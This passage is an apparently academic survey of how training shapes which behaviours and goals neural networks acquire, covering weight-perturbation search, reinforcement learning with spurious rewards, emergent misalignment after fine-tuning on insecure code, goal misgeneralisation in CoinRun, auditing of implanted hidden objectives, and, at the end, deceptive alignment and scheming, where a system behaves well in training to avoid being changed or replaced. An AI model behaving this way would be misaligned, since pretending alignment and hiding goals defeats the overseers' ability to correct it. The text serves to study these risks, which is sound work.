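Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured the share of neighbouring weights. They took Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and added independent normal noise, with a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.005$, to every weight. If $s(\theta)$ is the score of a model with weights $\theta$ on some task, the *solution density* is

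$$\delta(m)=P\left[s(\theta+\epsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\right],$$

the chance that random noise $\epsilon$ raises the score by at least $m$. This is the counterpart of a mutation probability, since it depends on the current weights.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share of 500 perturbed models that did at least as well as the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. The share that gained at least five points also grew with model size. Most perturbations improved one task and harmed others.

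Gan and Isola used a small network that continues curves to show how training data affect which functions lie close to a network's weights. Without pretraining, small random changes to the weights hardly altered the network's output. After pretraining on a mixture of lines, waves and steps, such changes produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a new line well. After pretraining on lines alone, the network already continued lines almost perfectly, so random changes couldn't help.

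They also turned random perturbation into a training method:

1. Make 5,000 perturbed copies of the model.
2. Score each copy on 200 training examples.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. Answer each new question by a majority vote of those 50.

The table compares its accuracy with that of two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, and with evolution strategies, which combine the scores of many perturbations into repeated small steps. All four used the same amount of computation for training.

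| Model and task | Original | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | Select and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Countdown | 0.1% | 14.8% | 13.0% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 58.8% | 71.6% | 72.1% | 71.7% | 76.4% |
| OLMo-3 7B, Countdown | 64.8% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 71.0% | 85.0% |
| OLMo-3 7B, chemistry | 27.2% | 40.2% | 51.0% | 45.2% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, Countdown | 10.8% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 60.3% | 63.6% |

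The comparison favors select-and-vote, which uses 50 answers per question while the others use one. When the other methods also voted, they reached about 79% on Countdown with OLMo-3. Some of the gain is also just better formatting. For a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights, select-and-vote got 86.7% on GSM8K, of which 19.0 points came from questions the original model had answered correctly in the wrong format and 12.3 points from questions it had got wrong.

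Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains without changing any weights. They gave every token in the vocabulary a fixed random bonus or penalty, then selected and voted as before. On a set of competition maths problems, this raised OLMo-3's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%. Perturbing the weights gave 74.7% with the same number of candidates. Sampling answers from the original model and voting, without selection, gave 77.7%.

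The gains are therefore poor evidence that the nearby weights contain new skills. A "specialist" may be much the same model with slightly different preferences between words. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights. The largest model in their language experiments has 7 billion parameters, well below the size at which Gan and Isola measured the highest densities.

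### Good weights that are hard to find

If a share $\delta$ of perturbations are good enough, the chance that $N$ random tries include at least one is $1-(1-\delta)^N$. At a density of one in a thousand, 5,000 tries almost always include a good perturbation, while 200 tries include one 18% of the time. This calculation assumes blind search and a perfect test of quality. A method that learns from its earlier tries may need fewer, and a search with a noisy test may pick the wrong candidate.

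Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, used the scores of earlier weight perturbations to choose the next one. On Countdown with the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 200 guided tries found a model with 9.3% accuracy, while 1,000 random tries found one with 6.8%. With a larger model, one run out of ten reached 34.5%, against an average of 19.7%. Cendra and colleagues couldn't find the region from that run again, even when they searched the same 64-dimensional slice of weight space. In a GSM8K run, the last eight points of improvement on the 200 examples used for selection brought no improvement on new questions.

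*Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes* (Lžičař) tested whether a high density of good perturbations makes them easy to find. Each search got the same number of tries and had to choose a candidate before seeing the test results. On four sets of Countdown problems, searches restricted to a few fixed directions beat the dense alternative on two sets and lost on two. Choosing candidates using the test answers gave stronger results, so better candidates existed than the ones chosen without them. The audit covers only one model and one puzzle, but it supports treating the density of good perturbations and the ease of finding them as separate properties.

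Gradient descent can find very small changes that are useful. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained only one constant vector per layer and added it to the network's internal values for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains small extra matrices, reached 74.5%. Because the added vector is the same for every input, any difference between the answers to two inputs has to be computed by the original network. On these tasks, fine-tuning seems mostly to switch on abilities the model already had.

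Fine-tuning can also teach a model things it could not have learned in pretraining. Gröger and colleagues taught models two such things, an arbitrary letter cipher and an arbitrary table of words. When they kept only the part of LoRA's change that was common to all inputs, the models retained 74% of the gain on these tasks, compared with 92% for rules they could already follow.

### Reinforcement learning and the answers a model samples

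Written examples can show a model answers that it would almost never produce itself. In reinforcement learning the model has to produce an answer before the reward can favour it. Suppose a model gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, which depends on an adjustable score for each answer, and that the answer earns reward $r_i$. The average push on that score is proportional to

$$p_i\,(r_i-\bar r),$$

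where $\bar r$ is the average reward. If only the correct answer earns a reward of 1, its push is 0.16 when the model gives it 20% of the time and about one millionth when the model gives it once in a million attempts. The odds formula for rare mutations has the same structure, since it multiplies how often a variant arises by its advantage.

GRPO compares the rewards of several answers to the same question. With eight answers at a time, a one-in-a-million solution appears about once in 125,000 visits to the question. If all eight answers fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that visit.

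Researchers measure the range of a model's solutions with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. On a test with two problems, a base model might solve one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After training, it might solve the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average accuracy on a single attempt would rise from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost always solve both, while the trained model would still solve only the first.

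*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that, across several model families and training algorithms, trained models did better with few attempts, but base models overtook them when the number of attempts, $k$, was large. The paper concludes that the trained models' reasoning paths were all already present in the base models.

A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so whether a path counts as present depends on the number of attempts. On questions with short numerical answers, some correct answers among 256 attempts may also come from faulty reasoning. Still, the drop at large $k$ is hard to explain if training mainly adds new solutions.

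This limit isn't absolute. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) first finds problems near or beyond what a base model can solve, provides teacher guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 improved for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The teacher supplies the missing variation, much as an experimenter might add a rare mutant to a population, and reinforcement learning then makes that variation common.

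Longer training could in principle do this without a teacher. Solving easier problems may change what the model samples on harder ones, just as a population can reach ten leading 1s in small steps when a single jump is very unlikely. The base model's samples limit what training can reward at first, but they don't determine what it can reach after many of these changes.

### Rewards with no information

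In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can raise accuracy even when the rewards do not favor correct answers. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), models such as Qwen2.5-Math improved substantially with random or incorrect rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such reward schemes: rewarding answers by coin flip, rewarding only wrong answers, and rewarding answers that match a wrong answer the model often gives.

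A coin-flip reward has no relation to the answer, so by the formula above its average push is zero. But GRPO also *clips* its updates: it stops pushing a token's probability up or down once the probability has changed by a set proportion, say 20%. A token with probability 0.1 gets no further upward push after reaching 0.12. A token with probability 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because a probability can't exceed 1, so clipping only stops downward pushes, once the probability has fallen to 0.72. On balance, random rewards can therefore favour tokens that are already likely.

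According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. If a model's most common way of solving problems is also its most accurate, making it more common will raise accuracy. Shao and colleagues' result fits this account, with random rewards amplifying a method that one family of models already used often. Models that rarely used such a method would gain little.

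Memorised answers are a rival explanation for the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results in this area to test questions that leaked into the pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* traces the gains to layers that it links with memorisation, but it treats a question as leaked if the model's answer changes from wrong to right, which assumes part of the conclusion. *Exploration vs Exploitation* used data that its authors believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen. Under either explanation, the information behind the gains came from pretraining, not from the reward.

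### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also bring out behaviour that is absent from the training examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

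Many functions fit the insecure code equally well. One writes insecure code but behaves normally elsewhere, and another behaves badly everywhere. They differ only on prompts outside the training data, so a Bayesian learner's odds between them depend on what it learned before fine-tuning. Pretraining text probably contains more authors who are malicious in general than authors who are malicious only when writing code, so pretraining may have made some characters more frequent than others. The same code has an innocent explanation when it is requested for a security course.

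Several studies found signs of such characters inside models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared models before and after fine-tuning and identified a "toxic persona" feature in their internal activity that most strongly controlled the effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that strengthening a single feature in an aligned model could make as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. A search of one million web documents linked those features to stories about villains and domination, though this link doesn't show that the stories created the features.

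Nadaf looked for the structure in a model with 14 billion weights before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave the model identical answers, attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a careful one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. But blocking the directions Nadaf found also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the experiment doesn't show that the broad behaviour can be removed without losing the narrow task too.

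Soligo and colleagues (2026) studied why training doesn't settle on the narrow solution. They found that general misalignment is much easier to reach than narrow misalignment, as measured by efficiency and stability (reported in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights reduces the training loss a lot, and stable if random disturbances to that change do little harm. Zhang and colleagues also tried to steer a model towards a narrower solution by varying the learning rate in different ways while training it on risky financial advice. None of their runs combined a similar or lower training loss with much better behaviour elsewhere. This result only weakly supports the idea that the narrow solution is harder to reach, because other kinds of training might still find it.

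Some results don't fit the idea that fine-tuning simply chooses between intact characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) found that harmful fine-tuning made a model's answers under one persona less consistent and made different personas less distinct inside the model. Costa and Vicente argue that the model's ability to represent characters deteriorates.

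The effect also varies with the setup. In Nadaf's runs, training on insecure code led to 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers and training on the educational version led to 4.5–8.0%, whereas the original study found more misalignment with insecure code. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that an apparently rapid recovery in its experiments came largely from differences in the length of the training answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad generalisation as contested.

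### Density, probability and distance

The evidence that pretraining makes some behaviours "frequent" comes from three different measurements.

| Measurement | What it shows | Where it has most bearing |
|---|---|---|
| Density in weight space, as in Gan and Isola | Share of random weight changes that give a result | Random search |
| Sampling probability, as in pass@k | How often a fixed model gives an answer | Reinforcement learning |
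| Size of the update, as in Soligo and colleagues | How far the weights move to reach a given loss | Gradient descent on examples |

A behaviour can require only a small change to a model's weights and still be very hard to find by random perturbation. Suppose that moving the weights a distance of 1 in one particular direction makes the model misbehave. If the model has 7 billion weights and each is perturbed with standard deviation $\sigma=0.005$, a typical perturbation has a length of about 420 but moves only about 0.005 in that direction. A distance of 1 is 200 standard deviations away, so random perturbation would essentially never produce the behaviour. Gradient descent could reach it easily if the training examples consistently push the weights in that direction.

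Sampling probability can differ from both. Nadaf's model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts before fine-tuning, but gave some after a few hundred training steps. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only such answers would have had almost nothing to reward at the start, whereas training on written examples supplies the behaviour directly.

Of Soligo and colleagues' measures, stability is the closest to volume, because a solution that survives random disturbances has more equally good weights around it. By contrast, Nadaf's measurements of the starting model imply less volume within a given rise in loss for the weight changes associated with the misaligned persona. The loss had no flat directions among those changes, and its total curvature there was about seven times that of random directions. However, these curvatures describe the weights before fine-tuning, so they don't compare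 the volumes of the narrow and general solutions.

Researchers could compare the volumes of general misalignment and misalignment limited to financial advice by collecting many nearby weight settings that make the model give bad financial advice, then counting how many also make it misbehave on other subjects. If general misalignment has the larger volume, most of these settings should produce misbehavior on other subjects too. Random perturbation might never produce a model that gives bad financial advice, so researchers would probably need a guided method like the random walk that Pakman and colleagues used on small image networks.

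## What counts as an output when the output is a goal

To compare the volumes of weight space that produce narrow and general misalignment, researchers need a rule that assigns each weight setting to one or the other. They have to decide when two inputs count as giving the same output before they can measure its frequency, and what a description of the output must specify before they can measure its complexity. RNA researchers start from a definite list of shapes, which they can group into broader classes, but nobody has such a list for goals.

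A *learned goal* is what a trained system's behaviour is directed at, including in situations that training did not cover. There are at least six ways to treat a learned goal as an output.

| Output | What we can observe | Differences it merges |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All of them, if we have the network | None |
| Full input-output function | A sample of inputs | Different weights that compute the same function |
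| Policy (the rule that chooses an action in each situation) | Actions in the situations the agent reaches | Differences in output that don't affect its actions |
| Behaviour in a chosen set of situations | All of it, if the set is small | Everything the agent would do elsewhere |
| Reward function that the behaviour maximises | Nothing directly, so we infer it from actions | Different ways of earning the same reward |
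| Internal representation that steers behaviour | Internal activity, and the effects of changing it | Differences elsewhere in the network |

Each of the first four rows combines outputs from the row above, so frequencies add up as we go down. This stops working at the fifth row. Reward functions don't sort policies into separate groups, because one policy can maximise many of them. Representations don't either, because two networks can compute the same function by different internal steps.

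### A coin at the end of a corridor

In a simplified version of an experiment with the video game CoinRun, an agent stands in the middle of a corridor, and during training a gold coin always lies at the right end. "Go right" and "get the coin" therefore produce the same behaviour in training. The 2025 paper *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines a *proxy goal* as one that encourages behaviour similar to the intended goal's in training but not in new situations. If the designer wanted the agent to get the coin, "go right" is a proxy goal.

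To calculate frequencies, we need a map. Suppose the agent is a single unit whose three weights come independently from the same bell curve, centred on zero. It moves right if

$$w_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3>0$$

and left otherwise, where $x_2$ is 1 if the coin is on the left and $x_3$ is 1 if the coin is silver. In training both are 0, so the agent succeeds whenever $w_1$ is positive, which is true of half of all random weights.

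All these successful weights give one output if we count only behaviour in training, and two if we also count behaviour with a gold coin on the left. With the gold coin there, the agent still goes right for 75% of the successful weights and goes to the coin for the other 25%. Testing with a silver coin on the left splits each group again.

| Gold coin on the left | Silver coin on the left | Share of successful weights |
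|---|---|---|
| Moves right | Moves right | 62.5% |
| Moves right | Moves left | 12.5% |
| Moves left | Moves left | 17.9% |
| Moves left | Moves right | 7.1% |

"Get the coin" now has a frequency of 17.9% if the agent must go to both kinds of coin, 25% if only gold matters, and 37.5% if turning left for either kind is enough. The weights are the same in all three cases.

"Go right" remains the most common goal under each of these definitions because this unit tends to make the same move everywhere. In a map without that bias, the ranking can depend on the definition. If the agent followed a table that assigned a random move to each situation, each row above would have a 25% share. "Always go right" would then be as common as "get both kinds of coin", but only a third as common as "turn left for at least one kind".

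A large group of goals can also be frequent even if each goal in it is rare. If 1,024 variants of a goal each have a frequency of $2^{-30}$, their combined frequency is $2^{-20}$, but this doesn't give any single variant a 20-bit description. Joe Carlsmith warns in *Scheming AIs* (2023) against confusing the simplicity of a set of goals with the simplicity of a given goal in the set.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise the same difficulty about a mouse looking for cheese. Its goal could be this piece of cheese or any piece, now or later, and each added condition makes a slightly different goal. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This seems too strong once we fix the situations and the groups, because the 25% above is then a fact about the unit. But they show that the choice of groups needs a justification,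 based, for example, on which differences in behaviour would cause harm.

### Rewards with the same best policy

Moving the coin separates "go right" from "get the coin", but no test of behaviour can separate some reward functions. A reward function gives a number for each step, and the agent maximises the total, with each later step counting for less by a factor $\gamma$. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward function leave the best policies the same. The best-known kind is *potential shaping*, which gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ into

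$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $a$ is the action.

Suppose the coin is two steps to the right, taking it earns 1 and ends the episode, and $\gamma=0.9$. Going straight to the coin is worth $0+0.9\times1=0.9$. Let $\Phi$ be 5 for the middle square and 0 everywhere else. The first step then earns $0.9\times5=4.5$ and taking the coin earns $1-5=-4$, so the total is still $4.5-0.9\times4=0.9$. An agent that stops on the middle square and stays there loses 0.5 on every further step, for a discounted total of zero. The new reward function seems to reward the middle square and punish taking the coin, but the best policy is still to take it.

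This ambiguity is harmless if we only want to predict what the agent does. But watching an ideal agent also puts almost no constraint on the rewards in places it never visits. Skalse and colleagues show that these rewards only have to be low enough that leaving the usual route isn't worthwhile. If rewards can depend on where an action leads, two reward functions can also agree in training but differ arbitrarily wherever the same actions have different effects.

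An imperfect agent can reveal more about its reward function than a perfect one if it makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward, because the rate of each mistake then indicates how much reward it loses. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two reward functions give the same policy of one standard type only if they differ just by potential shaping and by moving reward between an action's possible results without changing the average.

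Even if we know an agent's reward function, its behaviour in a new situation also depends on what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows the effects of both on its usual patients. For new patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure constant, two models of the disease fit everything the AI has done so far but imply opposite treatments. With outcomes scored from 0 to 1, the second treatment's expected advantage could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. In other cases the same method can rule out some actions, and this is easier if the new conditions were common in training.

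### Why simplicity doesn't identify the reward

So far we have assumed that the agent is good at pursuing its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They split an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. Many pairs give exactly the same policy. For an agent that always gets the coin, they include:

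| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best actions | Getting the coin is good |
| Chooses the worst actions | Getting the coin is bad |
| Follows a fixed policy whatever the reward | Everything is worth 0 |
| Chooses the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever this agent does, 0 for anything else |
| Chooses the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever this agent does, 0 for anything else |

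The first pair is the reasonable one. We might hope to find it by choosing the pair with the shortest description, but this fails for the following reasons:

1. Any pair can be turned into its policy by a short program that runs the planner on the reward function. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Each of the last three pairs needs only the policy and a few extra instructions. For example, the third pair uses the policy as its planner and sets every reward to 0.
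3. These three pairs are therefore within a small constant of the simplest possible pair.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few instructions, so the second pair is about as simple as the first.

More observation doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that we know the whole policy. The constant depends on the programming language, and an artificial language could give the reasonable pair a one-symbol name. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair for a human is more complex than the degenerate ones, since it has to specify exactly how people are irrational.

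The result doesn't contradict simplicity bias in neural networks. The parameter-function map outputs a policy, and all five pairs produce the same one, so they have the same frequency. But we can't infer that training finds simple goals from the fact that it finds simple policies. The difference could matter if further training improved the planner, because an agent that gets the coin by planning badly would then start to avoid it. To choose between the pairs, we need assumptions about how the agent plans, or evidence from inside the agent.

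### Four measures of a goal's complexity

People who call a goal simple may have different measures in mind.

| Measure | What it depends on | "Go right" compared with "get the coin" |
|---|---|---|
| Length in a human language | Which concepts have short names | About equal |
| Program length | The programming language and the form of the input | Shorter, if the program has to find the coin in an image |
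| Length given a model's concepts | What the model has already learned | About equal, if it already recognises coins |
| Volume in weight space | The architecture and the distribution of weights | Three times as large for the unit above, with gold coins |

The third measure is a form of conditional complexity. If a model has a million concepts, picking one takes about 20 bits, even if a program that recognises a coin from scratch would be long. Pretraining can therefore remove most of the advantage that "go right" has from being a shorter program. The learning coefficient is related to the fourth measure, but it describes the volume near one solution.

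These measures can rank two goals in opposite orders. For example, "get gold, avoid silver" is shorter in English than "go right unless a silver coin is on the left", but the corridor unit can't compute it. The unit would have to move right when a gold coin is on the right or a silver coin is on the left, which requires $w_1>0$ and $w_1+w_2+w_3>0$, so $2w_1+w_2+w_3$ must be positive. It would also have to move left in the other two cases, which requires $w_1+w_2\le0$ and $w_1+w_3\le0$, so the same sum can't be positive. The shorter goal therefore has zero volume, while the longer one takes up 2.9% of the successful weights. A network with an extra layer could compute both goals and might rank them differently.

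*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) uses another relative measure, the number of bits per step by which a policy departs from the agent's default. If the default is to go right half the time, always going right departs from it by 1 bit per step. If the default is to go right 90% of the time, always going right departs from it by only 0.15 bits per step, and always going left by 3.3. The paper also finds that specifying a goal more finely changes how much complexity an agent needs to reach it.

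A goal and the policy that achieves it can also differ greatly in complexity. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) predicts that this gap will grow as systems improve, because their objectives can stay simple while their methods become more elaborate. A strong chess program, for instance, is much longer than the rules of chess. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) describes a reverse case, in which the environment produces patternless observations but rewards the agent just for copying them. Evidence that networks favour simple functions bears most directly on the policy's complexity.

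### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how strongly a system pursues a goal chosen in advance by comparing how well two models predict the system's actions. One model assumes that the system pursues the goal with some degree of skill, and the other gives every action the same probability. Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or right equally often and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based model gives the mouse's actions an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for the other model, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69.

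In the corridor with the coin always on the right, an agent that goes right scores 0.69 both for reaching the right end and for getting the coin. If the coin is on each side half the time, the same agent scores 0 for getting the coin. An agent that always avoids the coin would also score 0.69, because the measure ignores whether the agent maximises or minimises the reward. The score also depends on which outputs count as possible goals. If the agent's own actions are included, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score.

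Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare how often a policy comes up under two methods: picking policies at random, and picking reward functions at random and finding a near-optimal policy for each. If a gold coin can be on the left or the right, there are four possible policies, including "always go right" and "get the coin", and each has a frequency of 1/4 under the first method. Under the second, if the rewards depend only on whether the agent gets the coin, "get the coin" rises to 1/2 and "always go right" falls to zero. Counting goals can therefore give a very different frequency for a behaviour than counting policies.

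A model can perform badly because it lacks skill, even when it is pursuing the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure where a model's performance falls between random performance and the best its abilities allow. They tested eight language models on tasks such as building the tallest tower from blocks of unknown height. Most didn't make full use of their abilities, often because they measured the blocks too few times. The researchers supplied the goal, so the score can't be used to identify any other goals the models learned in training.

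### Looking for goals inside models

A *probe* is a simple function that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that a probe must be simple to avoid trivial results, and that researchers also alter the internal activity to check whether that activity affects the network's output.

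In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied both steps to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, as it moved through text mazes towards a square named in its instructions. Their probes placed that square within two steps of its true position on average, even in the largest mazes. About 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct in the maze the probes reconstructed, so many mistakes may come from a poor internal map rather than a different goal. But altering the model's internal activity changed its moves only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. The evidence that the representation steers the model is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it exists.

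When there was no door to open, the same model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Describing its goal as "reach the square" would not distinguish it from a model that ignored keys.

Probes aren't needed when people can read a policy directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision-tree agent in a grid where the target was always in the top right corner. The tree showed that the agent hadn't learned to look for the target, and the agent got stuck when the target moved. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict such failures from an agent's training history. It trains agents to seek one object, or two in succession, and treats their goals as a few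 hidden quantities that change predictably during training. If this works, those quantities would provide a short list of outputs to count.

Other researchers plant a goal and test whether auditors can find it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a 2025 study that analysed eight auditing techniques and had auditors examine a language model without knowing the hidden objective its developers had trained into it. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), such work shows that audits can recover implanted objectives. In these tests, researchers have already written down the objective, so they can check the auditors' answers against it. For a goal that arises on its own, auditors would also have to decide which of its possible descriptions to count as correct.

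## What the bias implies for which goals training finds

If training favours simple functions, it may also favour simple goals. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Several goals fit the training signal equally well.
2. Training returns each of them roughly in proportion to its volume.
3. Simpler goals have more volume.
4. So training tends to find the simplest goal that fits, whether or not the designers intended it.

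People have drawn opposite conclusions from this. *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?*, an early forum post, reaches a hopeful one. Its example is a very capable version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, that is told to "tell me a story". Siri could copy a story from the internet, or it could kidnap a great author and force them to write one. The post predicts that Siri will copy one, because the instructions for copying are much shorter. However, this compares plans, and a simple goal can require an elaborate plan. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) also relies on simplicity but predicts that training will produce systems that only pretend to share their designers' goals.

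### Experiments where several goals fit

The first premise can hold by accident. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left, must get past obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

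Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. A rough calculation shows how so few episodes could be enough. Two percent of 10,000 episodes is 200. If "get the coin" predicts the rewarded behaviour better than "go right" by 0.1 nats in each, the total is 20 nats, which offsets prior odds of almost 500 million to 1 in favour of "go right".

In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), one reader pointed out that this fix wasn't guaranteed to work, because the agent could have learned any of an astronomical number of strange rules that also match the episodes with a moved coin. It learned to seek the coin instead, presumably because the strange rules are more complex. So the bias toward simplicity may have favoured "go right" at first, and then the intended goal once "go right" no longer fit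 the data.

CoinRun doesn't show that volume was the cause, because the agent may have learned to move right before it learned to seek the coin. Moving right probably earns rewards early in training, before an agent can recognise a coin. Another game makes this explanation more plausible. Agents earned rewards by opening chests with keys, and in training there were more chests than keys. When there were more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. "Collect keys" isn't obviously simpler than "open chests", but collecting keys had always been a useful step towards a reward.

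*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing the role of volume, using image classifiers. In the training images, several cues always agreed. For simple drawings these were colour, shape, size and orientation, so one class might contain only small red squares at a single angle. In the test images the cues no longer agreed, and each in turn determined the correct answer. With three classes, for example, a network that uses only colour would score 100% when colour determines the answer and about 33% when shape does.

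The networks preferred colour. On photographs of faces, where the cues were age, gender and ethnicity, they preferred ethnicity. Scimeca and colleagues also found that solutions based on the preferred cues were far more abundant in weight space, which they attributed to the cues' lower descriptional complexity. This is the best single piece of evidence for the argument, because the cues fit equally well and the preferred ones were both simpler and more abundant. But the study covers only a handful of cues, and colour is probably also quicker to learn than shape.

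Language models start fine-tuning from pretrained weights, and this can change which solution is simpler. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were the nineteenth century on unrelated subjects, for instance by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. "Use old names for birds" would have fitted the examples just as well. A plausible explanation is that the model already had a concept of nineteenth-century writing, and using it everywhere took less change than restricting it to birds. Emergent misalignment follows the same pattern, with fine-tuning on insecure code leading to misaligned behavior on unrelated subjects. We don't know the volumes of the narrow and broad solutions in either case.

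### From classifiers to agents

The second premise applies the sampling claim to goals. The best evidence for that claim comes from image classifiers that started from random weights and stopped training at the first perfect fit, and the claim fails for some other classifiers. It is even less certain for agents, because an agent's actions determine what data it gets, whereas a classifier sees the same images whatever it has learned. An agent that always runs right may never find out what would have happened if it had gone left, so a goal it learns early can keep it from seeing the evidence that would correct that goal.

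Hubinger treats the premise as an open question. If training has *low path dependence*, similar runs end at much the same solution, and the solution's simplicity matters most. If it has *high path dependence*, the result depends on which changes happened to come first. As evidence for low path dependence, he cites the work of Mingard and colleagues, and networks that memorise arithmetic problems for a long time and then arrive at the exact algorithm. He also cites evidence for high path dependence: copies of BERT, an early language model, generalised very differently after fine-tuning on the same data. He leans slightly towards low path dependence.

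The third premise depends on what "simple" means. Carlsmith distinguishes the length of a program that does what the network does from the number of parameters the network uses to do it. He also warns against defining "simple" as "probable", which would make the premise trivially true. He suspects that the general upper bound on frequency has this problem too, since under any distribution over weights the more probable functions get shorter codes.

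He is right about the exact bound, which measures complexity relative to the map. But the formula used in practice measures complexity by compression, which doesn't depend on the map, and the multiply-and-threshold map with a random table shows that this formula can fail. Carlsmith agrees that the measurements on networks are more interesting than the theorem. But those measurements concern functions with short tables of outputs, and a goal isn't such a function. At best, they give us some reason to expect simple policies.

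Carlsmith also questions whether the usual explanation for simplicity bias extends to goals. A classifier that prefers simple rules does well because real-world patterns tend to be simple, but there are no "true goals" for a simple goal to match (unless some form of moral realism is correct). This removes only one reason to expect the bias. If simplicity bias comes from the architecture, it could affect goals whether or not it is useful there.

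Even if all three premises hold, it doesn't follow that training finds the simplest goal. Each complex goal has a smaller volume, but as with random functions, there could be enough of them to make up for this. The simplest goal would then be the most likely single result, but training would usually find a more complex one. The conclusion also requires that few complex goals fit.

### Counting goals that lead to deception

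A *deceptively aligned* system behaves well in training because doing so helps it pursue a different goal later. Carlsmith calls a system a *schemer* if it does this to gain power for itself or other AIs. In both cases, the system expects that bad behaviour would lead its developers to change or replace it.

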